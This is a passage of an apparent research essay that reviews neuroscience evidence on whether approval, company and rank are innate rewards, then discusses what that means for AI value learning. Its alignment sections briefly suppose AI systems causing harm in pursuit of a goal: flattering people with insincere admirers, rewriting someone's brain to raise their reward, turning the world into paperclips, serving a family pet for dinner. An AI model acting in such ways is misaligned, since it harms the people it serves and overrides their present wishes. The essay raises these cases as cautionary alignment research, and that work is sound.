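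The unpleasantness of rejection therefore does not seem to come from the same brain activity as physical pain, at least in the regions usually cited as evidence that it does. This removes one argument that disapproval is innately punishing, but it doesn't show that disapproval becomes punishing through learning, since hunger is innately unpleasant and doesn't feel like a burn either. A break-up is also an unusual example of disapproval. When participants described their thoughts, 40 per cent of their negative words expressed sadness and only 10 per cent pain, and much of the sadness may have been about losing someone's company.

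Losing company and meeting disapproval may affect the brain differently. *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain-Wide Representations Across Social Contexts* compared responses to seeing other people separated or excluded, and found that different brain networks contributed to each. Participants rated the separations as more painful to witness than the exclusions. Because the study measured empathy, it can only suggest how people respond to their own losses. Still, it is a reason not to treat evidence about loneliness as evidence about approval.

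### Ten hours alone

Depriving people of company can test whether they need it as they need food, which measuring their response to praise cannot. If they do, going without company should make them crave company in particular. Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, tested this on 40 healthy adults with plenty of friends. Each person spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without messages, social media or fiction. On another day they went without food for the same ten hours, and a third, ordinary day served as a comparison. Each evening, in a brain scanner, they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, as a pleasant but neutral comparison, flowers.

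After a day alone, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100 after isolation, while their craving for food averaged 80 after fasting. People also varied more in how much they craved company than in how much they craved food.

The researchers focused mainly on the midbrain region that contains the dopamine neurons. They defined it in two ways, by anatomy and by which parts responded most to novelty and expected money in a separate task. Under the second definition, the region responded as they had predicted, more to food after fasting than after isolation, and more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting. Under the anatomical definition, they found clear evidence only for the food result. The effect for social pictures was about a tenth as large as the effect for food and could easily have been due to chance.

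The result is harder to interpret because, after isolation, the midbrain did not respond significantly more to social pictures than it had on the ordinary day. The difference between the two deprived days came at least partly from a weaker response to whatever the person was not missing. Tomova and colleagues suggest that deprivation narrows motivation to the unmet need instead of strengthening it. That would resemble the homeostatic formula, in which one large need reduces the reward for meeting another. However, the researchers did not control what people ate or whom they met on the ordinary day, so some may have arrived hungry or short of company.

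They also trained a program to tell, from the midbrain activity of people who had fasted, whether they were looking at food or flowers, then tested it on social pictures. It was right 54.2 per cent of the time after isolation, slightly but significantly better than guessing. It was right 53.4 per cent of the time on the ordinary day, so isolation made hardly any difference. A more direct comparison gave the theory more support, because the pattern for social pictures after isolation was closer to the pattern for food in hungry people than to the pattern for food on the ordinary day.

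The two cravings differed outside the midbrain. In the striatum, fasting strengthened the response to food mostly in the nucleus accumbens, while isolation strengthened the response to social pictures in the caudate. A general signal of wanting could therefore start in the midbrain and affect different areas depending on what the person lacks.

The behavioural evidence that people come to crave company is better than the evidence from the scans. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* also compared isolation with going without food. Loneliness and the wish for contact grew with each hour alone, and hunger grew with each hour without food, but isolation did not make people hungrier and fasting did not make them lonelier. The effects of going without food were almost twice as large as those of isolation.

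Chronic loneliness seems to go with a weaker response to company, whereas a person who has eaten too little for months does not usually lose interest in food. In the experiment by Tomova and colleagues, people who were lonelier in everyday life craved company less after the day alone, and their midbrains responded less to social pictures. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes the same weakened response in other research on chronic loneliness. Perhaps people stop expecting company to be rewarding when it has long been disappointing, which would be a learned effect on top of whatever need they started with. But the lonelier participants also had weaker midbrain responses to food, so people who respond less to rewards in general may be more likely to become lonely.

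It is also uncertain whether isolation makes people want company specifically or rewards of all kinds. *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025) reports a general effect in adolescents. If a few hours alone made every reward more attractive, a stronger response to friends would not be evidence of a separate social need.

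None of these studies concerns status, and none isolates approval. The social pictures had captions such as "Joking around with friends", and an evening of joking combines talk, laughter, touch, distraction and approval. To test whether people crave approval itself, researchers could compare volunteers who spend ten hours alone, with friends, or with pleasant companions who never show what they think of them. If approval has its own homeostatic reward, the last group should crave praise but not company.

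### The need for company in mice

In mice, researchers can find the neurons that respond to isolation and switch them on and off. For *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, a 2023 preprint published in revised form in *Nature* in 2025, Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent sniffing, grooming and crawling under its sister at reunion. This behavior faded within minutes, as eating slows when an animal becomes full. Isolation did not increase the mice's interest in a plastic tube or a rubber toy, so they were not just restless.

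The rebound after isolation varied widely among six strains of mice. It was strong in one strain (FVB), moderate in three, and weak or absent in two. This suggests that genes affect how much a mouse needs company, in line with Byrnes's point about dog breeds and food.

The researchers found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. One group became active when a mouse was alone and fell quiet when its sister returned. The other became active at reunion. Eating and being held up by the tail had little effect on the first group, which suggests that those neurons don't simply respond to hunger or stress.

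Liu and colleagues then gave the neurons a light-sensitive protein so they could switch the cells on or off with light. When they activated the isolation neurons in mice that lived in groups, the mice sought out company as if they had been alone. They also avoided the part of the cage where the light came on, so the activity was unpleasant. Switching the same neurons off in isolated mice reduced the rebound. When the reunion neurons were activated instead, mice preferred the place where it happened, and isolated mice were satisfied with less company. The reunion neurons connect to the ventral tegmental area, and dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when the mice met again.

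In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Catherine Dulac, who led the work, compared the system to the brain's "counter" for hunger. The comparison is fair because appetite also depends on two opposed groups of hypothalamic neurons. These findings are far better evidence of a primary reward than any scan of a person being praised. The cells belong to genetically distinct types in a part of the brain that governs other innate needs, and activating them is pleasant or unpleasant in itself.

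The mice needed touch. Mice that lived for three days behind a perforated divider could hear and smell their sisters, but when reunited they behaved as if they had been completely alone. A drug that dulls touch made isolated mice take longer to be satisfied. Mice without a type of skin neuron that responds to gentle stroking showed a slightly weaker rebound, so other touch neurons must contribute too.

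Harlow's cloth mothers inspired the last test. Isolated mice could run through a plastic tunnel lined with soft cloth, or through a bare one. After 30 trips through the cloth tunnel, they sought less company when they met another mouse, while trips through the bare tunnel had no such effect. During the cloth trips, more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons became less active and about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons became active.

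*Food, water — and a friendly face*, the title of the Harvard Gazette's 2025 report on this work, is misleading. FVB mice are blind by the time they are weaned, so the sight of a face could not have satisfied them. The circuit responds to something on the skin, which an innate detector can pick up without any concept of a companion.

Byrnes guesses that his proposed flag for other people lies in the same part of the hypothalamus, but these neurons don't behave much like it. The flag should turn on for a sister who can be heard but not touched, and it should stay off for a piece of cloth, although he expects innate detectors to make mistakes. The flag could use other cells nearby, or people could rely more on sight and hearing than mice do.

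If gentle touch is innately rewarding to humans as it is to mice, it could be one of the rewards that give smiles their value in Skinner's account. Liu and colleagues did not study approval or rank, and there is no reason to think that a mouse detects admiration when its sister grooms it.

Other recent work supports a need for company, though the studies disagree about how isolation affects appetite. *Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving* identifies oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals between neurons, as part of the route to the dopamine neurons. Blocking oxytocin receptors also reduced the rebound in Liu and colleagues' mice. Those mice lost weight when isolated, and activating one branch of the isolation neurons made mice eat less. But in *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*,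 mice ate more after a short isolation, and those that ate most were also keenest on company. The length of isolation may matter. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* notes that researchers have no agreed definition of short and long isolation, so two studies of "acute" isolation may involve different states.

### Rank in monkeys and mice

In *Monkeys Pay Per View*, Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) let thirsty male macaques choose between juice alone and juice with a picture of another monkey. They varied the amounts to work out how much juice each picture was worth to the monkeys. The males gave up some juice to see the faces of high-ranking members of their group, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones.

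This shows that rank affects what monkeys find worth looking at, but not that they enjoy having rank themselves. *Neural systems that facilitate the representation of social rank* reports that subordinates monitor dominant animals in species from fish to humans, which helps them avoid aggression, notice chances to rise in rank and learn from successful individuals. The monkeys also knew the animals in the pictures, so they had learned whose faces were worth giving up juice to see.

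In many species, animals must also learn their own rank, since they don't inherit it. People may use particular brain regions to learn about rank. Kumaran, Melo and Duzel (2012), in *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies*, taught volunteers one hierarchy of people and one of things. Activity in the amygdala tracked their growing knowledge of the hierarchy of people, but not of the hierarchy of things. This suggests that the brain treats rank among people as special, but the participants were learning who outranked whom, which isn't necessarily rewarding.

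In monkeys, rank also correlated with the volume of grey matter in the amygdala, hypothalamus, brainstem and parts of the basal ganglia, according to research cited in *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates*. The hypothalamus and brainstem are in Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. But the correlation could arise because living at the top or bottom of a group changes the brain. The review calls the differences adaptations, which assumes this explanation.

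The most informative experiments change an animal's rank. Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss*, used a contest in which two mice meet in a narrow tube and one has to back out. They rigged it so that dominant mice kept losing to their subordinates. The losers dropped in rank and showed behaviors that researchers treat as signs of depression. They recovered when they regained their rank. Forced defeats, unlike ordinary ones, produced the neural signature of a negative prediction error. This signal reached the lateral habenula, a brain region that responds to disappointment and helps suppress reward.

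Losing rank is therefore bad for a mouse, and the experiment shows cause and effect, whereas studies of people mostly show correlation. But the error doesn't show why the defeat was bad. The loser may have missed an expected r, if winning is innately rewarding, or lost some V(s′), if winning matters because winners get the best food and sleeping places. More simply, a mouse that has always got through the tube expects to do so again, and may be reacting to the blocked path as much as to the defeat. An ordinary loser expects to lose, so either account explains why its brain showed no such error.

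Researchers could separate these explanations by raising mice in cages where winning in the tube never led to better food, warmth, space or mates. The case for an innate reward would be much stronger if the winners still became depressed when they lost their rank, but mice that met an equally unexpected obstacle in an empty tube did not. Rank in the tube is a measure of dominance, so prestige would need a separate test.

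### What infants respond to

Infants have had less time than adults to learn what approval brings, and some social responses appear very soon after birth. *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (Farroni et al., 2002) found that newborns shown two faces side by side looked longer at the one looking straight at them than at the one looking away. This is evidence for the innate eye contact detector that Byrnes's circuit needs. But things can attract attention without being rewarding, and eye contact can accompany anger as easily as approval.

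Smiles are a closer match for approval. In *Social conditioning of vocalizations in the infant* (Rheingold, Gewirtz and Ross, 1959), an adult responded whenever a three-month-old made a sound. The babies made more sounds, then fewer again when the adult stopped responding, so the response seems to have been rewarding. It consisted of a smile, clucking noises and a light touch on the belly, so the touch alone might have been enough. The babies may also have already learned to associate smiles with food. At eight feeds a day, a three-month-old has had roughly 700 meals, most of them from someone who was probably smiling.

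Infants understand something about dominance before they can talk. In *Big and Mighty*, Thomsen and colleagues (2011) showed them cartoons in which a large and a small figure blocked each other's way. Towards the end of their first year, infants looked longer when the large figure gave way to the small one, as if they had expected the opposite. An innate reward for rank would need this kind of comparison, but the infants were watching other figures and may not have cared about their own position.

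An absence of early responses to rank would not be strong evidence against an innate reward for it either. Puberty is innate but starts years after birth, and an innate reward for rank could likewise start only once a child has rivals.

### How the evidence compares

In the table, "untested" marks a criterion that none of these experiments addresses. The entries for food rely on the experiments with sugar and water, and the entries for company rely partly on Harlow's experiments with monkeys.

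| Criterion | Food | Company | Approval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior learning | Strong for sweet taste | Some, mainly for soft touch | Weak: newborns notice eye contact, which need not be friendly | Untested: infants expect size to win, but may not want to win |
| Innate detector | Strong in mice | Strong in mice, through touch | None identified | None identified |
| Persistence | Some | Some, but contact never wholly stopped | Untested | Untested |
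| Deprivation and satiety | Strong | Strong in mice, moderate in people | Untested separately from company | Mostly against: people with high standing often care more |
| Not a means | Strong for nutrients, disputed for taste | Some, but it may be a means to touch | Weak: touch, help and company remain possible sources | Weak: separated from acceptance, but not from other benefits |

Food has the strongest experimental support as a primary reward, and company has the strongest of any social candidate. A good deal of evidence from other mammals counts against the claim that humans have no innate social rewards. The support for approval and rank is much weaker, mostly because the right experiments are missing. The one entry that counts against rank is not decisive, because an innate reward need not depend on deprivation.

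The best experiment on approval would have to control, from birth, what approval leads to. Researchers could not do this to children, but they might do it with infant macaques. Macaques greet each other by smacking their lips, a friendly gesture that people can imitate. Suppose human keepers raised the infants and kept their own faces covered except during planned encounters. In each encounter, a keeper would look at the infant and either smack their lips or keep a neutral expression.

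For one group, food, stroking and play would always follow the friendly expression and never the neutral one, much as in an ordinary childhood. For the other group, they would follow half the encounters with each expression, so the expression would not predict them. The second group would still need these benefits because Byrnes's circuit requires the keeper to register as a friend, and a keeper who never brought anything good might not. The experiment could then miss an innate reward.

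Let the benefits be worth 1, let γ be 0.9, and suppose that any innate reward for the friendly expression is worth 0.4. The two accounts then predict how much more an infant should value the friendly expression than the neutral one:

| What the infant has experienced | Learned value only | Innate reward as well |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits follow only the friendly expression | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 1.3 − 0 = 1.3 |
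| Benefits follow half of each kind | 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 | 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4 |

Both accounts predict a clear preference in the first group, and nobody knows the size of the innate reward precisely enough to tell 0.9 from 1.3. Every adult praised in a brain-scanning study belongs to something like this group. Only the second group can distinguish the accounts. If those infants pressed a lever more often for the friendly expression than for the neutral one, learned value could not explain it.

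The infant might still enjoy seeing a friendly face even when the friendliness was directed elsewhere. To test this, the researchers would add encounters in which the keeper smacked their lips at another infant. Preferring to be the target would suggest that the infant finds approval rewarding, while liking both equally would fit sympathy or a liking for the expression itself. The researchers could then look for neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to the friendly expression, and silence them while the infant learned which of two levers produced it. If the infant no longer learned to prefer that lever but still learned normally when the reward was juice, they would have found a source of reward specific to approval, much as Grove and colleagues found one for water.

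An ethics committee might well refuse the experiment because it would deprive infant monkeys of their mothers, which is known to harm them. The experiment would also depend on lip-smacking meaning roughly the same thing to a macaque as approval means to a person. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because humans may have evolved a reward for approval after their ancestors separated from those of macaques.

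## What the dispute means for inferring human values

Whether approval is a primary reward also matters for value learning, the project of having an AI find out what people value and act on it. Most value learning relies on what people choose or say. Some researchers want to use the brain's reward system as well, because they think people's values develop from it. An AI that worked this way would need an account of which rewards are innate, and neuroscientists disagree about whether approval is one.

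The best-known method for learning values from choices is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this method and the methods that train chatbots on human feedback both assume that a reward function or a utility function can represent human preferences well. A utility function gives each outcome a number that reflects how strongly someone prefers it.

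### Starting from the reward system

An AI that learns only by watching people may do harm before it has learned enough. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot that knows the family pet is nutritious but doesn't understand why the family keeps it, and so serves it for dinner. A robot that started with better assumptions about people would need fewer examples and make fewer such mistakes.

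Sarma and Hay suggest taking those assumptions from research on mammals. They divide human values into what people share with other mammals, what human cognition adds, and what several thousand years of social and cultural history have added. For the mammalian part, they use Panksepp's seven emotional systems. The AI would start with these systems as a rough model of what people care about, then refine it by observing people or studying their books and films.

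Sarma and Hay hope this would also make some conflicts easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, they seem to disagree, but if one just likes spice and the other noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit both. Sarma and Hay think many conflicts between cultures may be similar. But the example works only because spice and noodles can go in the same dish. If people want high rank for its own sake, some conflicts will remain even when everyone understands everyone else's motives, because high rank is scarce.

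Panksepp's list includes attachment but not approval or status, and an AI that started from this list would be slow to notice if people valued approval in itself. Suppose that each observation of a woman is three times as likely if she values approval in itself as if she wants it only for its benefits. If the AI starts by thinking the two equally likely, three such observations will make it more than 95 per cent sure that she values approval in itself. If it starts at 5 per cent, it will need six to be that sure. If its starting assumptions rule this out, no number of observations will be enough. This slowness is a fault only if approval is a primary reward. If people learn to value approval for what it brings, the AI should need more evidence before concluding otherwise.

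In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that an AI needs to know why people prefer things. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, however high. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. An AI that knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership could not have worked out what they would think about flights. If it had known why they cared about owning land, it could have predicted that aircraft passing high overhead would do them little harm.

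Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that a person comes to value for their own sake after receiving rewards in situations the concepts cover. These concepts come with pleasant or unpleasant feelings, which he suggests store at least part of the brain's value function (V in the prediction-error formula). On this definition, values are learned, but an AI inferring them would still begin with the reward function. It would first map the person's sources of reward, which in Sotala's examples include food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions, and perhaps needs for competence, autonomy and good relationships. It would then find out which concepts have become attractive or unattractive to her and use them to rank possible outcomes.

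When the AI could not tell what someone would think of an unfamiliar situation, it would estimate how much reward she would get from living in it. That estimate could depend on whether approval is a primary reward. Suppose the situation surrounds her with admirers who never do anything for her. The AI should expect her to grow fond of this life if approval is primary, but to lose interest eventually if its value is all learned. As a safeguard, Sotala adds that the AI should also check whether its plans are acceptable under her present values. This would stop it from rewriting her brain to increase her reward if she objects to that now. He acknowledges that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

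In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) turn the idea into a research programme. They want to infer the brain's reward functions and its loss functions, which measure the errors that a learning system tries to reduce. AI developers could then copy the useful ones and leave out any that encourage aggression or the pursuit of power. The paper applies this to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. If each extra paperclip brought less reward, just as food becomes less rewarding as a person gets full, the AI would have much less reason to continue.

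Unlike Panksepp, Mineault and colleagues include affection and social recognition among the primary rewards, alongside food, water, sleep, sex and parental care. But they say researchers understand the social rewards poorly, so their list doesn't settle the dispute over approval. An AI that used it would be taking Byrnes's side without much evidence.

### Why behaviour is not enough

In 2000, one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, described a basic problem with the method, which is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing between reward functions. One was to prefer those that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives.

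Ruling out trivial reward functions isn't enough. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had shown that one can change a reward function in a particular way without changing which behaviour is best. Let Φ be a function that gives each situation any number one likes. The new reward is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added part, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is called a shaping term. It works like a loan, because whatever a person gains on entering a situation she has to pay back on leaving it. Over a sequence of situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping terms add up to

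[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next pair of brackets. As long as Φ stays within some limit, only −Φ(s₀) is left in the long run. This term depends only on where the person started, so it can't make one plan better than another.

For example, let γ be 0.9 again, and let Φ be 1 for the bell that predicts a snack and 0 for everything else.

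| Event | Reward without shaping | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| The bell rings | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| A snack follows the bell | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| No snack follows the bell | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

With shaping, the animal innately enjoys the bell, gets nothing from the snack, and suffers if the snack doesn't come. Its best behavior is still the same as that of an animal that innately enjoys only snacks. The numbers in the last column are also the prediction errors of an animal that likes snacks and has learned what the bell means, because using the learned value V as Φ in the shaping term turns the reward into the prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s).

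An AI that only had to help the animal could ignore this ambiguity, since the same actions are best under both reward functions, even in a new environment. But a scientist could not learn from an experienced animal's behavior whether the bell or the snack was innately rewarding.

### Two people who choose the same job

Other ambiguities do matter to an AI meant to help people. Suppose that job A pays 50 and has prestige, while job B pays 70 and has none. Nora values the prestige in itself, at 30. Omar cares only about money, but expects the prestige to earn him another 30 later. Both choose job A, and then learn that the prestige will never lead to extra pay.

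| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Job A, before the news | 50 + 30 = 80 | 50 + 30 = 80 |
| Job B, before the news | 70 | 70 |
| Job A, after the news | 50 + 30 = 80 | 50 |
| Job B, after the news | 70 | 70 |

After the news, Nora still prefers job A, but Omar prefers job B. Nora's reward for prestige can change which job is best because, unlike a shaping term, it isn't cancelled out later.

Suppose an AI manages both careers and has seen only the original choices. If it thinks Nora is like Omar, it will respond to the news by moving her to job B, which is worth 10 less to her. If it thinks Omar is like Nora, it will leave him in job A, which is worth 20 less to him than job B. It would have no warning of either mistake, because the wrong model had correctly predicted every choice so far. The same error could later lead the AI to accept a grand title for Omar instead of a pay rise, or to damage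 Nora's reputation to get her a small bonus.

An AI that knew it was uncertain could do better. Let p be the probability that someone is like Nora. After the news, job A is worth 80p + 50(1 − p) on average, which is more than 70 only if p is above two thirds. If p is one half, the AI should choose job B and expect 70. If it could first find out who the person is like by asking a question that they answer truthfully, it would choose job A for people like Nora and job B for people like Omar. It could then expect an average of 75, which is 5 more than without asking.

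If someone stays in job A after the news, this doesn't show that prestige is a primary reward for her. Sotala distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal when they no longer lead to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which keep it. Both can be learned. Petra, for example, might have learned to value prestige because it once brought her friends, and if she now wants it even when it brings her nothing, she would make the same choices as Nora.

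The AI could treat Nora and Petra alike for this one decision, but the difference between them could matter over a whole career. If Byrnes is right that learned desires fade unless they track a lasting pattern in the innate reward function, Petra will gradually lose interest in prestige that brings her nothing she finds innately rewarding. An AI should then hesitate to trade much of her future pay for prestige. If prestige, or the approval that comes with it, is a primary reward for Nora, her interest is more likely to last.

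### Telling preferences from mistakes

The news distinguishes Nora from Omar only if both of them react to it sensibly. Nora might, for example, care only about money but stay in job A out of habit. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem is more general and that an AI cannot solve it by collecting more data. They described behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner that turns it into actions. People are not perfectly rational, so an AI has to infer both. But any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

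Omar's behaviour has at least three explanations:

- He wants money and is good at getting it.
- He wants to be poor, but always does what is worst by his own standards.
- He doesn't want anything, and follows a fixed set of rules that happens to produce these actions.

All three explanations predict everything Omar does, including his move to job B, so no further observation could rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI can't dismiss the last two by preferring the simplest explanation. The explanation that reverses both Omar's goals and his planning is hardly more complicated than the one that makes him rational, since it only adds "the opposite" in two places. The true explanation of a real person, with all her biases, is probably more complicated than either. An AI therefore has to start with some assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

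People make such assumptions all the time. Sotala describes an experiment in which children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats anyway. An AI that assumed they were rational would conclude that they preferred two treats to five. Adults don't conclude this, because they assume that children like treats and have trouble controlling themselves.

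This is perhaps the best argument for using the reward system to infer what people want. Evidence that sugar causes primary reward is a reason, apart from the children's pointing, to think that they want the treats. Similar evidence about approval might help us understand someone who works until she is ill to win her colleagues' admiration. She is more likely to be getting something she wants if approval is a primary reward. If she instead learned to value approval because it brings help, she may be seeking it where it no longer does. But knowing whether approval is innately rewarding would not settle the matter, since people often regret how much sugar they eat even though sugar is innately rewarding.

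### What recordings from the brain could add

Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers could work out rewards from prediction errors, using recordings from the brain's dopamine system. In the simplest case they would only have to rearrange the formula:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

This requires knowing V as well as δ. With δ alone, the ambiguity of shaping returns. When an experienced animal hears the bell, δ is 0.9, and when it gets the snack, δ is 0. These readings could come from an animal that innately enjoys snacks and has learned to give the bell a value of 1, or just as well from an animal with the shaped reward function, which innately enjoys the bell and has learned nothing.

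Recordings from before the animal has learned anything would distinguish the two, because only an animal with the shaped reward function would respond to the first bell. In human adults, recordings might distinguish Nora from Omar before either made another choice, because the news about pay should cause a negative prediction error in Omar but not in Nora. But Petra would react like Nora, so the recordings still would not show whether prestige was a primary reward.

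Another complication, according to Mineault and colleagues, is that the dopamine system carries several kinds of signal, which depend on the body's state and change over time. They suggest combining recordings with inverse reinforcement learning, so that each can rule out reward functions that the other allows. But they warn that inverse reinforcement learning has so far worked only for small problems, and under assumptions that probably don't hold for real people.

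Songbirds are another reason for caution about inferring innate rewards from dopamine activity. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song and compares its own attempts with that memory. Its dopamine neurons become more active when it sings better than expected and less active when it sings worse. This signal comes from cortex-like areas that helped it learn the tutor's song. A researcher who assumed that everything dopamine neurons respond to is innately rewarding would conclude that genes specify one particular tutor's song. It is more likely that the bird inherits a disposition to copy some tutor.

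Mineault and colleagues think the human cortex may use a similar route to make money or aesthetic standards rewarding. That would support Millidge's idea of rewards that start in the cortex. A person could also learn a standard from the people around her, and her dopamine neurons might then respond when she meets it, even if nobody praises her.

Another approach is to train artificial networks for different purposes and see which network's activity most resembles that of the brain. Mineault and colleagues found that the similarity scores for vision had hardly improved in six years. They also cite a study in which networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted equally well how the brains of people who spoke only English responded to podcasts. These listeners can't have been translating German, and a method that can't rule that out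 is unlikely to reveal whether someone values approval in itself or for its benefits.

They recommend better tests for comparing networks and more research on how people make decisions in natural settings where innate rewards matter. Most studies of human reward use simple gambling tasks, which reveal little about social recognition or affection.

### Whether reward functions are the right target

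Even if researchers could identify a person's reward function, maximising it might not be good for her. Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, notes that people value things in several ways. An AI could try to learn a person's choices, desires, beliefs about what is good, or reward function. On a conference poster, he tests each standard by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

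Butlin defines a reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. He lists food, sex and some social interactions as rewarding, and injury and illness as punishing. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friendships, so these are not on the list. He considers the reward function a person's most fundamental set of values, because she learns her other values from it and might have learned different ones in other circumstances.

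A life with a lot of reward might be quite a good one. It would contain plenty of food and little pain, and if social rewards require real friendships, it would contain those too. It might lack knowledge and achievement, but some psychologists think learning is rewarding in itself. If they are right, the life would probably include both.

Butlin also gives three reasons for doubt. First, the brain produces its own reward signals, so electrical stimulation might produce a life full of reward. Second, the relation between reward and pleasure is uncertain. If they are the same, a very pleasant simulation would count as a very rewarding life, although many philosophers think it would not be a good one. Third, people may not have a single reward function, because the brain seems to have several systems for learning values, which may use different reward functions. Juechems and Summerfield question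 whether reinforcement learning is a good model of human values at all.

If approval is a primary reward, both sides of Butlin's argument become stronger. Knowledge and achievement become more likely to be part of a rewarding life, because people admire them. But an AI could also supply approval without friendship. In Byrnes's theory, the innate circuit responds to signs that another person is pleased, and even to imagining that they are, so flattery could activate it as well as respect does. Isolated mice wanted less company after running through a cloth tunnel, which suggests that an innate social detector can be crude. An AI that tried to maximise approval might surround someone with insincere admirers.

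*Reward is not the optimization target* raises a different objection, based on artificial agents. It argues that reward changes how an agent thinks, for example by strengthening the habit of looking for rubbish and putting it away. On this view, reward doesn't express how good an outcome is, and the agent doesn't come to care mainly about the reward signal. If the same is true of people, Nora's reward function explains how she came to want what she wants, but it doesn't describe what she wants. She might turn down a life of constant flattery even if her brain would reward every minute of it. An AI that acted only on her reward function would ignore her refusal, whereas Sotala's safeguard would respect it.

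A person's reward function may still be useful for other purposes. For example, *Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions do not produce ruthless agents. This claim about how to train an AI could be true even if nobody should use human reward functions to decide what is good for people.

### Values in language and culture

Millidge thinks that most of the values worth giving to an AI are ones people learn from their culture, so he would study the parts of the cortex that represent concepts such as honesty and fairness and connect them with reward. He expects an AI that learns from human writing to form similar concepts, and to form them more accurately as it becomes more capable. He thinks the harder problems are getting the AI to pursue those values and to keep pursuing them under pressure.

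An advantage of this approach is that an AI could learn the values people profess without the drives that often lead them to act otherwise. Someone who writes that honesty matters may still lie to avoid embarrassment. Millidge sees no need to give an AI the innate circuits that lead to such lies.

However, what people write may be a biased sample of what they value. Nora might say that she took job A for the interesting work, because people would think less of her if she admitted to wanting prestige. An AI that learned only from her words might move her to an equally interesting job that nobody admired. If approval is a primary reward, this bias should be common, since people writing about their values would find it innately rewarding to seem to have values that others approve of. People who valued approval only for its benefits could learn the same bias, but an innate reward would make it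 harder to avoid, even in societies where people lose nothing by being frank.

One commenter on Millidge's essay similarly worried that an AI learning from the part of the mind that explains and justifies itself might acquire the values of a society, or of ideas that spread easily, rather than those of the people in that society. Millidge replied that this isn't necessarily bad, since any commitment to an outside goal has to draw on some motive a person already has. For example, a desire for approval may lead someone to take up charity work, but if she later comes to care about the charity itself, an AI would be wrong to conclude that she wants only approval.

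If approval is a primary reward, Millidge may still be right about which values an AI should learn. But a child would learn to value honesty partly because pleasing people is innately rewarding, and an AI that learned the concept of honesty from text would need some other reason to act on it.

### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that they have never had to choose between or talk about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want one either, because he can infer this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. Statistics can predict which songs a listener will like, but they are less useful for predicting people's preferences about a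 disaster that has never happened, and a powerful AI would most need to know what people want in such cases.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI should infer values from other values, as well as from behaviour. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. She values being vaccinated because she expects it to prevent the illness. An AI using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that vaccination is itself rewarding for her, but an AI that understood her reason could predict that she would welcome other ways of avoiding flu. He argues that inverse reinforcement learning, as researchers usually practise it, confuses reward with value, because it recovers the total value of an outcome, V, rather than the reward function that V partly came from.

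He separates the two in a formula:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here o is an outcome, r(o) is its intrinsic value, and each xᵢ is a further outcome that o might affect. The impact of o on x is the expected value of x happening or not if o happens, minus the same expected value if o doesn't happen. Suppose Omar thinks prestige would raise his chance of a promotion from 5 to 80 per cent, and the promotion is worth 40 to him. For Omar, r is 0 and the impact is 0.8 × 40 − 0.05 × 40 = 30, while for Nora, r is 30 and the impact is 0. After the news, the impact is 0 for both of them, so prestige is worth 30 to Nora and nothing to Omar.

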